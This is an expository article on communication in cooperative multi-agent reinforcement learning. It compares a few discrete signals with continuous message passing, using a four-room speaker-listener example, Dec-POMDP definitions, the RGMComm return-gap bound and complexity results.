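# Communication by a few discrete signals in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, compared with continuous message passing

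## Partial views, a shared reward and three ways of sharing information

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, programs called agents learn to work as a team. Each agent chooses actions based on what it observes, and learns by trial and error to earn the team more reward, a number that the task's designers assign to good and bad outcomes. Usually no agent sees everything. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) considers drone swarms on search-and-rescue missions, fleets of cars in traffic and underwater robots, all of which may have to communicate over links that carry little data.

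Agents with partial views have a reason to communicate, but what they can send varies widely between research settings. In some, an agent can only pick a symbol from a short fixed list. In others, the agents' neural networks pass each other long vectors of real numbers, or a single controller observes everything and moves every agent, with no messages at all. How much a team loses by having only the short list depends on what else changed along with it, so the definitions have to come first.

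### A speaker, a listener and four rooms

Suppose a corridor opens onto four rooms, one of which holds a goal. A speaker sees which room holds the goal but cannot move. A listener can walk and sees the rooms and its own position, but cannot see the goal. In each episode (one full run of the task), the goal is placed in a room at random, with each room equally likely. The episode ends when the listener enters a room, and the team receives a reward of 1 if that room holds the goal and 0 otherwise.

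Without a message, the listener finds the right room one time in four. If the speaker can send any of four symbols, A to D, the team can succeed every time, provided both agents use the symbols in the same way. Four symbols can be paired with four rooms in 24 ways, all equally good. The pairing the agents end up with is their protocol, which the speaker uses to choose a symbol for the room it sees and the listener uses to choose where to walk.

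The example simplifies a task that researchers have used for years. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), the listener must reach one of three coloured landmarks, and only the speaker sees which colour is correct. *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) uses five landmarks and a speaker that sends a message at every step. In *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025), the speaker has three signals, and both agents receive the negative squared distance between listener and goal as their reward. With this reward, a listener that ignores every signal can still get a middling score by heading for the point between the landmarks, whereas in the four-room example it has to choose one door.

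Because the speaker cannot move, whatever the listener knows about the goal must have come through the channel. If the speaker could move, it could inform the listener without a channel by standing in front of the correct door. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) calls informing others through visible actions indirect communication. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) calls it implicit communication and compares it to ants laying pheromone trails.

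### The Dec-POMDP

The standard model for such teams is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from these parts, with the four-room example filled in:

- a finite set of n agents (the speaker and the listener, so n = 2);
- a set S of states, each holding every fact that bears on what happens next (the goal's room and the listener's position), together with the probabilities of the starting states;
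- for each agent i a set Aᵢ of actions; one action from every agent makes up a joint action a;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that joint action a turns state s into state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), which gives one number for the whole team;
- for each agent a set Ωᵢ of possible observations, and an observation function that gives the probability of what the agents will observe after a joint action;
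- a horizon H, the number of steps before the episode ends, or a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Most work uses only one of the two.

Agent i's history hᵢ is everything it has done and observed so far. Its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability that it takes action aᵢ after history hᵢ, and all the agents' policies together form the joint policy. Solving the Dec-POMDP means finding a joint policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the (possibly discounted) sum of rewards over an episode.

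Two features of this definition make the problem difficult. Each policy depends only on its own agent's history, and the agents share a single reward. When the listener walks into the wrong room, both agents receive zero, whether the speaker sent the wrong symbol or the listener misread the right one. Some researchers use policies that react only to the latest observation, but Amato warns that these can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. For example, if the speaker signals once and the walk takes five steps, a listener without memory no longer has the message by its second step.

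### Signals as actions

A built-in channel is part of the environment. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) described one in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, in terms that closely fit the Dec-POMDP. At each step an agent picks an environment action u from a set U and a signal m from a set M. The action affects the world. The other agents observe the signal, but it has no direct effect on the world or the reward. Each agent's network takes as input the signals that teammates sent on the previous step. In the four-room example, the speaker sends C at step 0, and the listener, which knows nothing at step 0, reads C at step 1 and sets off.

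Amato points out that an ordinary Dec-POMDP can model communication if the signals are added to the agents' action and observation sets and any penalty for sending is subtracted from the reward. Theorists still often keep the channel separate because it makes the analysis easier to follow. Goldman and Zilberstein use a model they first presented in 2003, the Dec-POMDP-Com, which adds an alphabet of messages and a penalty for each. The alphabet includes a null message, with no penalty, for an agent with nothing to send.

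The theoretical models also assume faster delivery than many experiments do. In the Dec-POMDP-Com, the agents act, observe and then send messages, which arrive at once. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) splits each step into phases before and after communication, so an agent has its teammates' latest messages when it chooses its physical action. In the set-up of Foerster and colleagues, messages arrive one step late, which makes the four-room team wait a single step. In a task where the situation changes at every step, the same lag means that the listener always acts on outdated information.

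Built-in channels also differ in whether an agent must give up a physical action to send a signal. Sometimes it can do both in the same step. In a navigation task in *Decentralized Multi-Agents by Imitation of a Centralized Controller* (2019), where each agent's goal is known only to the others, every agent chooses one of five movements and one of ten symbols at each step. The action set is then U × M, which pairs every movement in U with every symbol in M. With five movements and four symbols, for example, there are 20 pairs, and a network that scored every pair would need 20 outputs. Foerster and colleagues score movements and signals separately, which requires only |U| + |M| outputs, or nine in this example.

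In other designs, sending a signal takes up the agent's turn. The agent then chooses one action from the union of U and M, which contains nine. ALEM, the environment in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), puts broadcasts in the same set of 60 actions as crafting and combat, so an agent that broadcasts while under attack does not fight back on that step. In Craftax-Coop, a game that Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025) presented in *Multi-Agent Craftax*, requesting a resource also takes up the turn, but teammates see the request for ten steps. The speaker in the four-room example has nothing else to do with its turn, so the two designs are equivalent there. Results from speaker-and-listener tasks are therefore weak evidence of how agents behave when signalling means giving up another useful action.

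### Vectors between networks

In continuous message passing the messages are vectors of real numbers, which one agent's neural network computes and another's takes in. Canesse and colleagues write the general scheme in two lines:

mᵢ = μᵢ(hᵢ)

aᵢ ~ πᵢ( · | hᵢ, messages from the other agents)

Agent i computes a message from its history with a learned function μᵢ, then draws its action from a policy that takes in its own history and the other agents' messages. The communication is continuous because each message is a list of d real numbers, though the same scheme would work equally well with symbols. The speaker in the corridor can send (0.31, −1.7, …) instead of choosing one of four symbols, and training shapes the listener's network to use the message.

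With more than two agents, each agent has to combine the vectors it receives, typically as a weighted sum. CommNet, an early system, gives every sender the same weight, so each agent receives a plain average. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (2026) lists this symmetry among CommNet's limits. If only one of a hundred senders has observed the goal, its vector makes up just a hundredth of the average. TarMAC, a later system, learns the weights instead. The sender attaches a second vector, called a signature, to its message. The receiver computes a query vector, and the dot product of query and signature determines the message's weight. A receiver can therefore learn to favour the sender that has observed the goal, but the system has to compute a score for every pair of agents.

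Continuous messages do not always arrive sooner than discrete ones. According to Canesse and colleagues, CommNet and TarMAC both pass messages between time steps, so information in TarMAC arrives one step late. Agents can make up for the delay by exchanging messages in several rounds within a step, but the traffic grows in proportion to the number of rounds. SLIM, Canesse and colleagues' own system, delivers its messages within the step.

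### One policy for the whole team

A centralized policy receives the histories of all the agents and chooses all their actions. The parts of the model stay as they were. What changes is the policy, which in the decentralized case is a product of separate pieces,

π(a | h₁, …, hₙ) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ),

and in the centralized case can be any rule that leads from the joint history to a joint action. In the corridor, a single controller sees the goal from the speaker's position and walks the listener to it. There is no signal and no protocol to learn. Agents that could exchange everything they observe at once, free of charge and without noise would be in the same position, as Amato notes. A centralized policy therefore sets the ceiling for every channel, at least for policies that are optimal; a learning algorithm may fall well short of it.

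One reason is the number of possible joint actions and policies. If each of n agents has |A| actions, there are |A|^n joint actions, which is 10,000 for four agents with ten actions each and 100 million for eight. The number of policies grows even faster. Amato counts the deterministic policies that base each choice on what has been observed, for four agents with four actions and five possible observations each, over ten steps. The number of decentralized joint policies has about 23.5 million digits, compared with about 2 × 10²⁸ digits for centralized ones.

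One way to avoid enumerating joint actions is to pick actions one agent at a time, as the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) does, basing each choice on those already made. With four agents and ten actions each, this means evaluating 40 options instead of 10,000. MAT still requires every agent's observation in one place when it picks the actions.

### Centralized training is something else

The centralized policy is easy to confuse with centralized training with decentralized execution, the most common way of training cooperative teams. In the latter, the designers pool information while the agents learn, typically in a simulator, and withdraw it afterwards. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent acts by a policy πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) on its own observation, and possibly on permitted messages. During training, a separate value function, V(s) or Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), estimates how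 good the situation is for the team. This function may use the full state, but the designers remove or ignore it at execution.

In the corridor, the value function's input includes both the goal and the listener. When the listener steps towards the third room and the goal is there, the value function can rate the step as good before the episode ends, and the training algorithm uses that rating to adjust the listener's policy. But the listener still cannot see the goal after training. Without the speaker's symbols, it would find the right room only one time in four, even if the value function had perfect information, while a centralized policy would find it every time.

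A method's category depends on which inputs each agent's policy needs after training, and the labels in the literature are not a reliable guide to this. Amato knows of no formal definition of centralized training with decentralized execution and uses the term broadly enough to include even parameter sharing, where all agents use copies of one network. MAT often gets the same label, although its agents cannot act without each other's observations. SLIM is a decentralized system with communication, because its shared value function takes in all the agents' observations only during training. Afterwards, each agent has its own observation and the messages it receives.

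### Two bits and 2,048 bits

A symbol chosen from a fixed set of K carries at most log₂ K bits, which is 2 bits for a set of four and about 3.3 for a set of ten. If an agent can also stay silent, and its teammates can tell silence from a signal, silence acts as one more symbol. A set of four then becomes a set of five, which raises the limit from 2 bits to about 2.3.

Researchers usually count the bandwidth of systems that pass vectors in numbers instead. Canesse and colleagues vary it from 1 to 64 floating-point numbers per agent per step. Their measure also accounts for how many rounds of messages an agent sends and what share of the team it sends them to. At the usual 32 bits per number, 64 numbers take up 2,048 bits, which a speaker sending one of four symbols per step would need 1,024 steps to convey.

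This figure is the most a message can carry, and a trained network may send far less information. The task also limits how much information is useful. In the corridor, the goal is in one of four equally likely rooms, so the speaker has exactly 2 bits to convey. A speaker that can send 2,048 bits cannot do better than one with four symbols, though it may be easier to train. The situation is different when the speaker sees something rich, such as a camera image or a map full of moving enemies, and has to choose which 2 bits of it to pass on.

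### What changes along with the channel

The most visible difference between symbols and vectors is capacity, but whether gradients can pass through the channel may matter as much for learning. A gradient measures how a small change in each of a neural network's internal weights would change its error, and the training algorithm uses it to adjust the weights. If the speaker sends a vector, a small change in its output makes a small change in what the listener receives, so the listener's error can travel back through the channel and correct the speaker's network directly. A symbol blocks this path. When Foerster and colleagues turn a network's output into a bit, the bit is 1 if the output is positive and 0 if it is not. Moving the output from 0.70 to 0.71 leaves the bit at 1, so the gradient is zero. Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning what to say and how precisely*, say this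 break in the gradient is why it is hard to learn how precise a message should be.

*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) concludes from the same fact that a continuous channel turns the agents into one large network, and that only the discrete bottleneck makes a simulation "genuinely 'multi-agent'". This is a fair description of training but fits execution less well, because agents that exchange short vectors still have separate histories and may know different things.

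An experimenter who replaces a built-in channel with a free exchange of vectors changes up to five things in one move:

| | Built-in channel | Free exchange of vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity per step | log₂ K bits | d real numbers, up to thousands of bits |
| Differentiability | none through the symbol itself | the receiver's error can reach the sender's network |
| Delay | often one step; none in many theoretical models | one step or none, depending on the method |
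| Cost in actions | from nothing to a whole turn | none |
| Who fixes the format | the designer of the environment | the designer of the learning method |

In the last row of the table, the environment fixes the number of symbols, their timing and their recipients, so every method tested in it faces the same problem. A method that adds its own vectors in effect changes the observation sets of the Dec-POMDP, so its agents solve a different and often easier problem than agents limited to the symbols. If they score higher, the score alone does not show which row of the table accounts for the difference.

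Some experiments isolate one difference between the rows. Canesse and colleagues shrink the vectors and leave the rest of the system unchanged, so only capacity varies. Foerster and colleagues compare two methods that both limit agents to discrete messages at execution, but one lets real numbers, and with them gradients, pass between agents during training. Since both methods use the same channel at execution, any difference in their results comes from how the agents learned.

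## What a few signals can achieve in principle

A speaker with four symbols and a thousand possible observations has to sort the observations into at most four groups, one per symbol. The listener learns only which group the observation belongs to, so it must act the same way for every observation in that group unless it can tell them apart from what it sees itself. What a small channel can achieve depends on how much reward the team loses by grouping observations together.

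### Sorting rooms into groups

Suppose the four rooms in the corridor now have different probabilities of holding the goal: 0.4 for room 1, 0.3 for room 2, 0.2 for room 3 and 0.1 for room 4. Without a signal, the listener should always walk to room 1, and it succeeds with probability 0.4.

With two symbols, the speaker can send A for room 1 and B for the other three. After B, the listener's best choice is room 2, the likeliest of the three, so the team succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The three other groupings that give rooms 1 and 2 different symbols do equally well. If those two rooms share a symbol, the team succeeds with probability at most 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Three symbols raise the success rate to 0.9 and four raise it to 1, so a fifth would not help.

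For any single decision, the value of a grouping is

Σₘ maxₐ Σ p(o) R(o, a),

where the inner sum runs over the observations o that share symbol m, p(o) is the probability of each, and R(o, a) is the reward for action a. The maximum stands outside the inner sum because the listener must settle on one action per symbol. If it could see o, it could pick the best action for each observation separately.

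A team can also make up for a small alphabet by taking more time. Two one-bit signals in succession identify any of the four rooms. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the second signal takes one extra step, the team is certain to succeed and its success is worth 0.9, compared with 0.7 from acting on one bit and 1 from a single four-way signal. If the discount factor is below 0.7, the team does better to act on the first bit. With a discount factor of 0.9, a code of uneven length is slightly better than always sending two bits. The first bit means "room 1" or "wait", the second means "room 2" or "wait", and the third separates rooms 3 and 4. This is worth 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.913, because the team can act after one bit when the target is the most likely room. The switch riddle, a prisoners' puzzle in which all communication passes through one light bulb, also depends on using more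 time to make up for limited capacity.

### Why more symbols cannot hurt the optimum

Adding a symbol cannot lower the best achievable return if the extra symbol carries no penalty. Any policy for K symbols is also a policy for K + 1 symbols in which the speaker never sends the new one.

This argument concerns the best policy that exists, which a learning algorithm may never find. The corridor is small enough to count every combination of speaker and listener policies. With K symbols, there are K⁴ ways for the speaker to assign symbols to rooms and 4ᴷ ways for the listener to assign rooms to symbols. Two symbols allow 256 combinations, of which 8, or one in 32, reach the optimum of 0.7. Four symbols allow 65,536 combinations, of which only 24, or about one in 2,700, reach the optimum of 1. With eight symbols, four more than the task needs, the share of optimal combinations rises to about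 one in 620, because several symbols can stand for the same room. Learning algorithms do not draw policies at random, so these shares do not predict how long training takes. They do show that adding symbols can change the share of optimal combinations without changing the optimum.

### From grouped observations to a bound

In tasks with many steps, the reward lost by grouping observations is harder to calculate because a poor action changes what the agents face later. Chen, Lan and Joe-Wong (2023), in *RGMComm* (Return-Gap-Minimization Communication), derived an upper limit on this loss, the return gap J(π*) − J(π, g). Here J is the average reward per step, and π* is the best policy when every agent sees all agents' current observations. The function g turns agent j's current observation oⱼ into a symbol mⱼ = g(oⱼ), and under π each agent acts on its own observation and the others' symbols.

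The proof begins with a policy change lemma. Let Q*(o, a) be the expected discounted return if the agents take joint action a after the joint observation o and then follow π*. The lemma expresses the gap as a sum of single-step losses. The loss at each joint observation is the Q* of π*'s action minus the Q* of π's action, weighted by how often π leads the team to that observation. The published lemma then replaces the Q* of π's action with the action value under π, which is never larger, so the sum is still an upper bound on the gap.

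Next, Chen and colleagues compress one agent's observation and leave the rest visible. For each possible observation oⱼ, they build a vector that lists Q* for every combination of the other agents' observations and the team's actions, weighted by how likely those observations are. If several values of oⱼ share a symbol, the team must choose its actions using the average of their vectors, which is the cluster centre. The loss is the average of the vectors' maxima minus the maximum of their average. In the corridor, the loss is exactly the shortfall from perfect success. Every vector there has a maximum of 1, and with no signal the average vector is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so the loss is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

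Observations whose vectors point in similar directions tend to favour the same actions, so the proof measures how far each vector lies from its cluster centre by the cosine distance,

D(x, y) = 1 − x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

The cosine distance is 0 for vectors with the same direction and 1 for vectors at right angles. Each action-value vector splits into a part along the cluster centre and a part perpendicular to it. The parts along the centre average out to the centre, so only the perpendicular parts cause loss. The length of each perpendicular part is the length of the vector times sin θ, where θ is the vector's angle to the centre. A cosine distance of ε gives sin θ = √(1 − (1 − ε)²), which is at most √(2ε). If ε is the average cosine distance over all observations, the loss from compressing one agent's observation is therefore at most O(√ε · Q_max), where Q_max is the length of the longest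 vector.

Finally, the proof replaces the observations of all n agents with symbols, one agent at a time, and adds up the losses:

J(π*) − J(π, g) ≤ O(√ε · n · Q_max).

O(·) means "up to a constant factor", which Chen and colleagues do not state. The bound holds for any finite alphabet. *RGMDT* (2024) later used the same cosine-distance argument for decision-tree policies, which also have to treat all observations in a group alike.

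The corridor gives an idea of how tight the bound is. If we treat the walk as one choice among four rooms, so that each room's vector has a single 1 and three zeros, the constant is √2 and only the speaker's observation needs compressing.

| Symbols | Best success rate | Actual loss | Smallest ε | Bound √(2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
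| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the grouping with the smallest ε is also one of the best, so cosine distance is a good way to choose a grouping here. However, the bound is too high to predict the loss well. It is 1.6 times the actual loss with no signal and almost 4 times with three symbols.

### One bit in a matrix game

Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with two agents. Agent 1 has two possible observations and two actions. Agent 2 has four possible observations, only one action for each, and a one-bit signal. All eight pairs of observations are equally likely. When agent 1 has its first observation, the rewards are as follows.

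| Agent 2 observes | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes action 1 | 53.2 | 4.5 | 58.5 | 0.3 |
| Agent 1 takes action 2 | 42.9 | 1.2 | 64.0 | 16.1 |

Without a signal, agent 1 should take action 2 after one of its two observations, for an average of 31.05. After the other observation it averages 35.6, so the team averages 33.325 overall. If agent 1 could see everything, the two averages would be 34.45 and 43.85, or 39.15 overall.

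Grouped by cosine distance, agent 2's first and third observations (0.03 apart) share one symbol, and its second and fourth (0.02 apart) share the other. After the first symbol, action 1 is better, with a total of 111.7 against 106.9. After the second, action 2 is better, with 17.3 against 4.8. This gives an average of 32.25 for agent 1's first observation. For agent 1's other observation, the grouping does not lower the average compared with full observation, so the team averages 38.05 overall, 1.10 less than with full observation. The published figures are 38.775 for the average and 0.3625 for the gap, because the paper gives the sum of 53.2 and 58.5 as 117.5 instead of 111.7 and makes a smaller error in the total for full observation. With the sums corrected, one bit closes about 81% of the gap that the team has without a signal, compared with 94% under the published figures.

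The grouping is poor for agent 1's first observation alone. Action 1 is best in the first two columns and action 2 in the last two, so putting the first two together would lose nothing. But agent 2 does not know what agent 1 sees, so it needs a grouping that also works for agent 1's other observation.

### Testing the proof

Several steps of the proof need conditions or repairs. The policy change lemma assumes that the agents' current joint observation is enough to predict the next one. This is true if the observations together reveal the state, but in a general Dec-POMDP they may not, and agents may then need their histories. The projection step omits the vectors' lengths, so the parts along the centre do not add up to the centre. Restoring the lengths repairs this step if no action value is negative. Under these conditions, the bound for compressing a single agent's observation holds.

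The extension to n agents has a more serious weakness. After the first swap, the team no longer sees everything, so the action values of its best policy are no longer Q*. Chen and colleagues still measure distances in Q* each time they apply the single-agent result, and they do not show that these distances also limit the losses from the later swaps. In the first version of the proof, the agents end up acting on symbols alone, while in the conference version each agent keeps its own observation. This difference is harmless, because an agent that can use its own observation does at least as well as one that ignores it.

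Even where the bound holds, it may be too loose to be informative. Chen and colleagues describe Q_max as the highest action value but define it as the length of a vector with an entry for every combination of the others' observations and the team's actions. The hidden constant can also grow with the square root of the number of combinations of the other agents' observations. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the experiments' discount factor of 0.95, an action value can reach 20, while the gap in average reward per step cannot exceed 1. If Q_max is 20 and the constant is √2, the bound rules nothing out for a two-agent team unless ε is below about 0.0003.

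The bound can also be large where the loss is zero. For example, if two observations have action values (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.9, 0.9), the first action is best for both, so they can share a symbol without loss, but the cosine distance between them is 0.38. Computing ε requires Q*, the action values of the optimal policy with full observation, so a designer would have to solve the centralized problem first.

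### The algorithm and its experiments

The algorithm replaces Q* with the estimates of a critic, a value function that takes every agent's observation and action as input during training. For each agent, the algorithm draws 256 past experiences and combines them with the 256 most frequent observations and actions of the other agents. The critic's predictions for these combinations form the action-value vectors. The algorithm then finds the 16 nearest neighbours of each vector by cosine distance and trains a message network to give neighbours the same symbol. After training, each agent needs only its own message network and policy.

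A second term in the training objective rewards the message network for using all symbols about equally often and for assigning each observation clearly to one symbol. Equal use can suit the task poorly. If one observation in a hundred calls for an emergency stop, for example, it may need its own symbol. The printed formula for the first term is also odd, because it multiplies the penalty for separating two neighbours by the distance between them. Separating identical vectors therefore incurs no penalty, and the most distant of the 16 neighbours get the most weight. The critic estimates the returns of the team's current policies, which act on partial observations and symbols, rather than the returns of the fully informed optimum. The algorithm therefore does not minimize the bound that motivates it.

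Chen and colleagues tested RGMComm on two tasks with continuous positions. In predator-prey, teams of two, three or six slow predators chase faster prey, earning 10 points for each collision and losing points for being far from the prey. In cooperative navigation, agents cover a set of landmarks while avoiding collisions with each other. The baselines included CommNet, TarMAC and other earlier systems in modes that send discrete symbols, and SARNet, an attention-based system that sends continuous messages. Predator-prey training ran for 300,000 episodes, and each baseline had three runs with different random seeds. RGMComm reached a higher average reward than every baseline in both tasks.

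Chen and colleagues varied the number of available symbols from 0 to 32 in a predator-prey task. With two symbols, the team earned nearly as much reward as a policy trained with full observation, and with more than four it earned more. In a navigation task, the team nearly matched the full-observation policy with four symbols and exceeded it with 16.

No team limited to symbols can beat the best policy with full observation, so the fully informed policy in these experiments was not optimal. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the size of the learning problem, since the number of joint observations grows exponentially with the number of agents, while a few symbols give each policy a short summary to learn from. This explanation is plausible, and the finding is useful for anyone choosing a system to train. Because the fully informed policy was not optimal, however, the measured gap is a different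 quantity from the one in the theorem. In navigation, the gap and the average cosine distance both shrank as the number of symbols rose from four to eight, which Chen and colleagues present as support for the bound. The trend is consistent with the bound, but the bound includes an unspecified constant, so no measured gap could have contradicted it.

RGMComm's better results than methods with continuous messages are not evidence that symbols are better than vectors. RGMComm learns its messages from a critic with access to all information, and its message network has two layers of 1,200 units, while its policy networks have layers of 64. The competing methods also used RGMComm's values for any settings they shared with it, and those values may not have suited them.

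In a smaller experiment, two agents in a four-by-four grid saw only their own positions and had three steps to meet at one of two targets. After training, they tended to send one symbol near the high-reward target and another near the low-reward one, and the receiver tended to move in a particular direction for each symbol.

*Task Effective Compression of Observations for the Centralized Control* studies a related design problem, in which a central controller receives the agents' observations over channels with a fixed bit budget. It also evaluates a compression scheme by the average return rather than by how accurately the controller can reconstruct the observations.

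### How hard it is to find the best policy

A good code can be hard to find even when we know it exists. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) studied the problem of deciding whether a Dec-POMDP with fewer steps than states has a joint policy whose expected return reaches a given target. They asked how the worst-case computing time grows with the size of the problem.

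The answer involves four classes of problems. P contains those that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains those whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those that need only a polynomial amount of memory. NEXP contains those whose proposed solutions may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

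Planning is P-complete for a single agent that sees the whole state and PSPACE-complete for one with partial observations. Bernstein and colleagues proved that it is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, each with its own observations. This remains true even if the agents' observations together reveal the state. Since P and NEXP are known to be different, no algorithm can solve all such problems in polynomial time.

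The proof is easiest to follow in the first version of the paper, which Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman presented in 2000 under the same title. It starts from a tiling puzzle, where the task is to decide whether a square board can be filled with tiles from a given set of types, following rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other. The puzzle is NEXP-complete because the side length n takes only log₂ n bits to write down, so a short description can specify a huge board.

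Bernstein and colleagues turn the puzzle into a task for two agents. The environment picks two squares at random, one bit at a time, and shows each agent the position of one square. Each agent then names a tile type for its square. The team receives 0 if the answers are compatible and −1 otherwise. The answers must match if the squares are the same, obey the puzzle's rules if the squares are neighbours, and give a fixed tile type for the top-left corner. Neither agent knows which square the other has, so each needs an answer for every square. The team can expect a return of 0 only if both agents follow the same valid tiling of the whole board. For a board with 1,024 squares on each side, choosing the positions takes 40 steps, but a policy has to cover more than a million squares.

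Communication would make this task easy. If both agents knew both positions, they could look up a pair of tiles that fits those two squares and would not need a tiling of the whole board. A channel with two symbols is enough if the agents can use it at every step without penalty, because each new observation is a single bit that an agent can pass on as it arrives. One one-bit signal at the end would leave most of the position unknown. Whether a channel is small therefore depends on how much each agent observes between signals.

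### What free and complete sharing changes

Pynadath and Tambe proved the general result behind this example. If messages are free, arrive instantly and can carry an agent's entire observation, then a team that always sends every observation can do at least as well as a team with any other communication policy. This is because an agent that knows everyone's observations can work out which messages its teammates would have sent under the other policy, and act as it would have after receiving them.

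Once all agents share every observation, they have the same history at each step. They can agree on a centralized policy in advance, which each agent uses to compute the joint action and carry out its own part. No agent has to guess what another knows, so the team faces a single-agent problem. Pynadath and Tambe summarize the consequences for four kinds of team.

| What the agents observe | No messages | Messages with arbitrary costs | Free, complete sharing |
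|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete | P-complete |
| Their observations together reveal the state | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Even together, they may not reveal it | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| They observe nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Sharing makes a difference only in the two middle rows, where agents know different things. The lower complexity in the last row does not imply better performance, because switching off every sensor makes planning easier but usually lowers the best possible return. Pynadath and Tambe also note that an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states can still be impractical, since that number may be enormous.

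A channel with four symbols does not meet the theorem's condition if each agent sees a camera image at every step. The agents still have different histories, so their problem does not reduce to a single-agent one. A Dec-POMDP can represent the signals as ordinary actions, so finding the best policy is no harder than NEXP. The table does not show how much easier two free bits per step make the problem.

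### When messages have a price

Goldman and Zilberstein studied teams that lose some reward for each message they send. Suppose each message in the corridor reduces the team's return by 0.2 and silence leaves it unchanged. A speaker that always names the room earns the team 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A speaker that stays silent for room 1 and names the others earns 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88, because silence stands for the most likely room. If each message reduces the return by more than 1, the team should never communicate, and its best return falls back to 0.4.

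Allowing agents to send messages at a penalty does not make the worst case easier, because the penalty can be so high that no message is worth sending, which leaves a problem without communication. Approximation does not avoid this difficulty in general either. Goldman and Zilberstein cite a 2003 result by Rabinovich and colleagues that even finding a near-optimal solution remains in the same complexity class.

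Some task structure makes the problem easier. If each agent's movements and observations do not depend on what the other agent does, and a message exchange reveals the full state, then the problem with a penalty for each message is NP-complete. An agent then needs to remember only the state at the last exchange, what it sees now and the time. Two rovers exploring separate areas before meeting would meet these conditions, as long as neither can move an obstacle into the other's path.

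Goldman and Zilberstein also asked which language a team should use. If the agents' observations together reveal the state and every message carries the same penalty, no language does better than sending raw observations. The agents then only have to decide when to communicate, because a shorter message would not reduce the penalty. If penalties differ between messages, it can be better to leave out some information, for example by sending one coordinate of a position instead of two. An agent with only a few symbols always has to leave something out. Goldman and Zilberstein left to future work the study of messages that convey only part of what an agent observes.

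## Learning a code from reward alone and from gradients

Two agents that start with random behaviour and learn only from the team's reward may never find a working code for the four-room corridor, even though one is easy to write down. This is because each agent can learn its half of the code only if the other already knows its half.

### Neither agent can start alone

Suppose the four rooms are equally likely and the speaker picks symbols at random. The symbols then carry no information, so the listener has no reason to use them. If the listener ignores them, the team succeeds one time in four whichever symbol the speaker sends, so the speaker has no reason to prefer one. Sending B for room 2 helps the team only if the listener happens to read B as room 2. Otherwise, as Foerster and colleagues point out, the missing reward discourages the speaker from sending that signal again.

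Besides being consistent, the speaker and listener must use the same code. With K symbols for K meanings, there are K! equally good codes, which is 24 for four symbols and 3,628,800 for ten. If the speaker and listener each settle on one of the 24 codes independently, their codes will match for one room in four on average, and the team will do no better than it would without a channel.

Game theorists use the term "babbling" for the outcome in which messages are random and ignored. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that when messages have no direct effect on the reward, babbling is always an equilibrium, so neither agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. A training run that ends with a useless channel has therefore converged to the wrong equilibrium, and a better optimizer may not help.

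This equilibrium can persist even when the speaker's symbols have some slight regularity. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) explain in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that if there is a single best way to act without messages, a listener should ignore a speaker whose symbols are close enough to random.

In the corridor with unequal rooms (0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1), suppose the speaker sends the right symbol with probability p and each wrong one equally often. At p = 0.25 the symbols are random. Until p reaches about 0.31, the listener's best response to every symbol is still to walk to room 1, so raising p from 0.25 to 0.30 doesn't increase the team's reward. Many learning algorithms also reward randomness to encourage exploration, which pushes the speaker back towards 0.25.

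### Signals trained like any other action

Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), the simpler of the two methods that Foerster and colleagues proposed, treats a signal as another action. Each agent's recurrent neural network keeps a memory from step to step and estimates the Q-value, or expected return, of each option. The network has separate outputs for physical actions and signals. The agent usually takes the option with the highest value, but explores at random with probability 0.05.

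After each episode, the algorithm compares every estimate with a target, which is the reward the agent received plus its best estimate for the next step. It then adjusts the network to shrink the difference, called the learning error. For signals, this error concerns only the symbol the agent sent and contains no information about what the listener would have done with another symbol.

Deep Q-learning normally uses experience replay, which stores past steps and trains on them many times. Foerster and colleagues disabled it because the partners are still learning, so a stored episode in which the listener read B as room 3 may soon be out of date and mislead the speaker. They also gave each agent its own previous action and signal as input, because an agent that sometimes acts at random cannot otherwise tell what it did. They report that both changes were essential.

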